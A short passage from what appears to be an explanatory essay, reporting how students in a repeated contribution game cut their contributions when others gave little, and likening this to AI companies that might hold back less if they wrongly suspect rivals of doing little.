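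The students saw exactly what everyone had contributed, and in the ten-round games they saw it after every round. Of those who didn't know the odds, 40% said they had contributed less than planned because others had contributed little. AI companies would often have to guess how much their rivals were holding back, so a mistaken suspicion that rivals were doing little could lead them to hold back less themselves.
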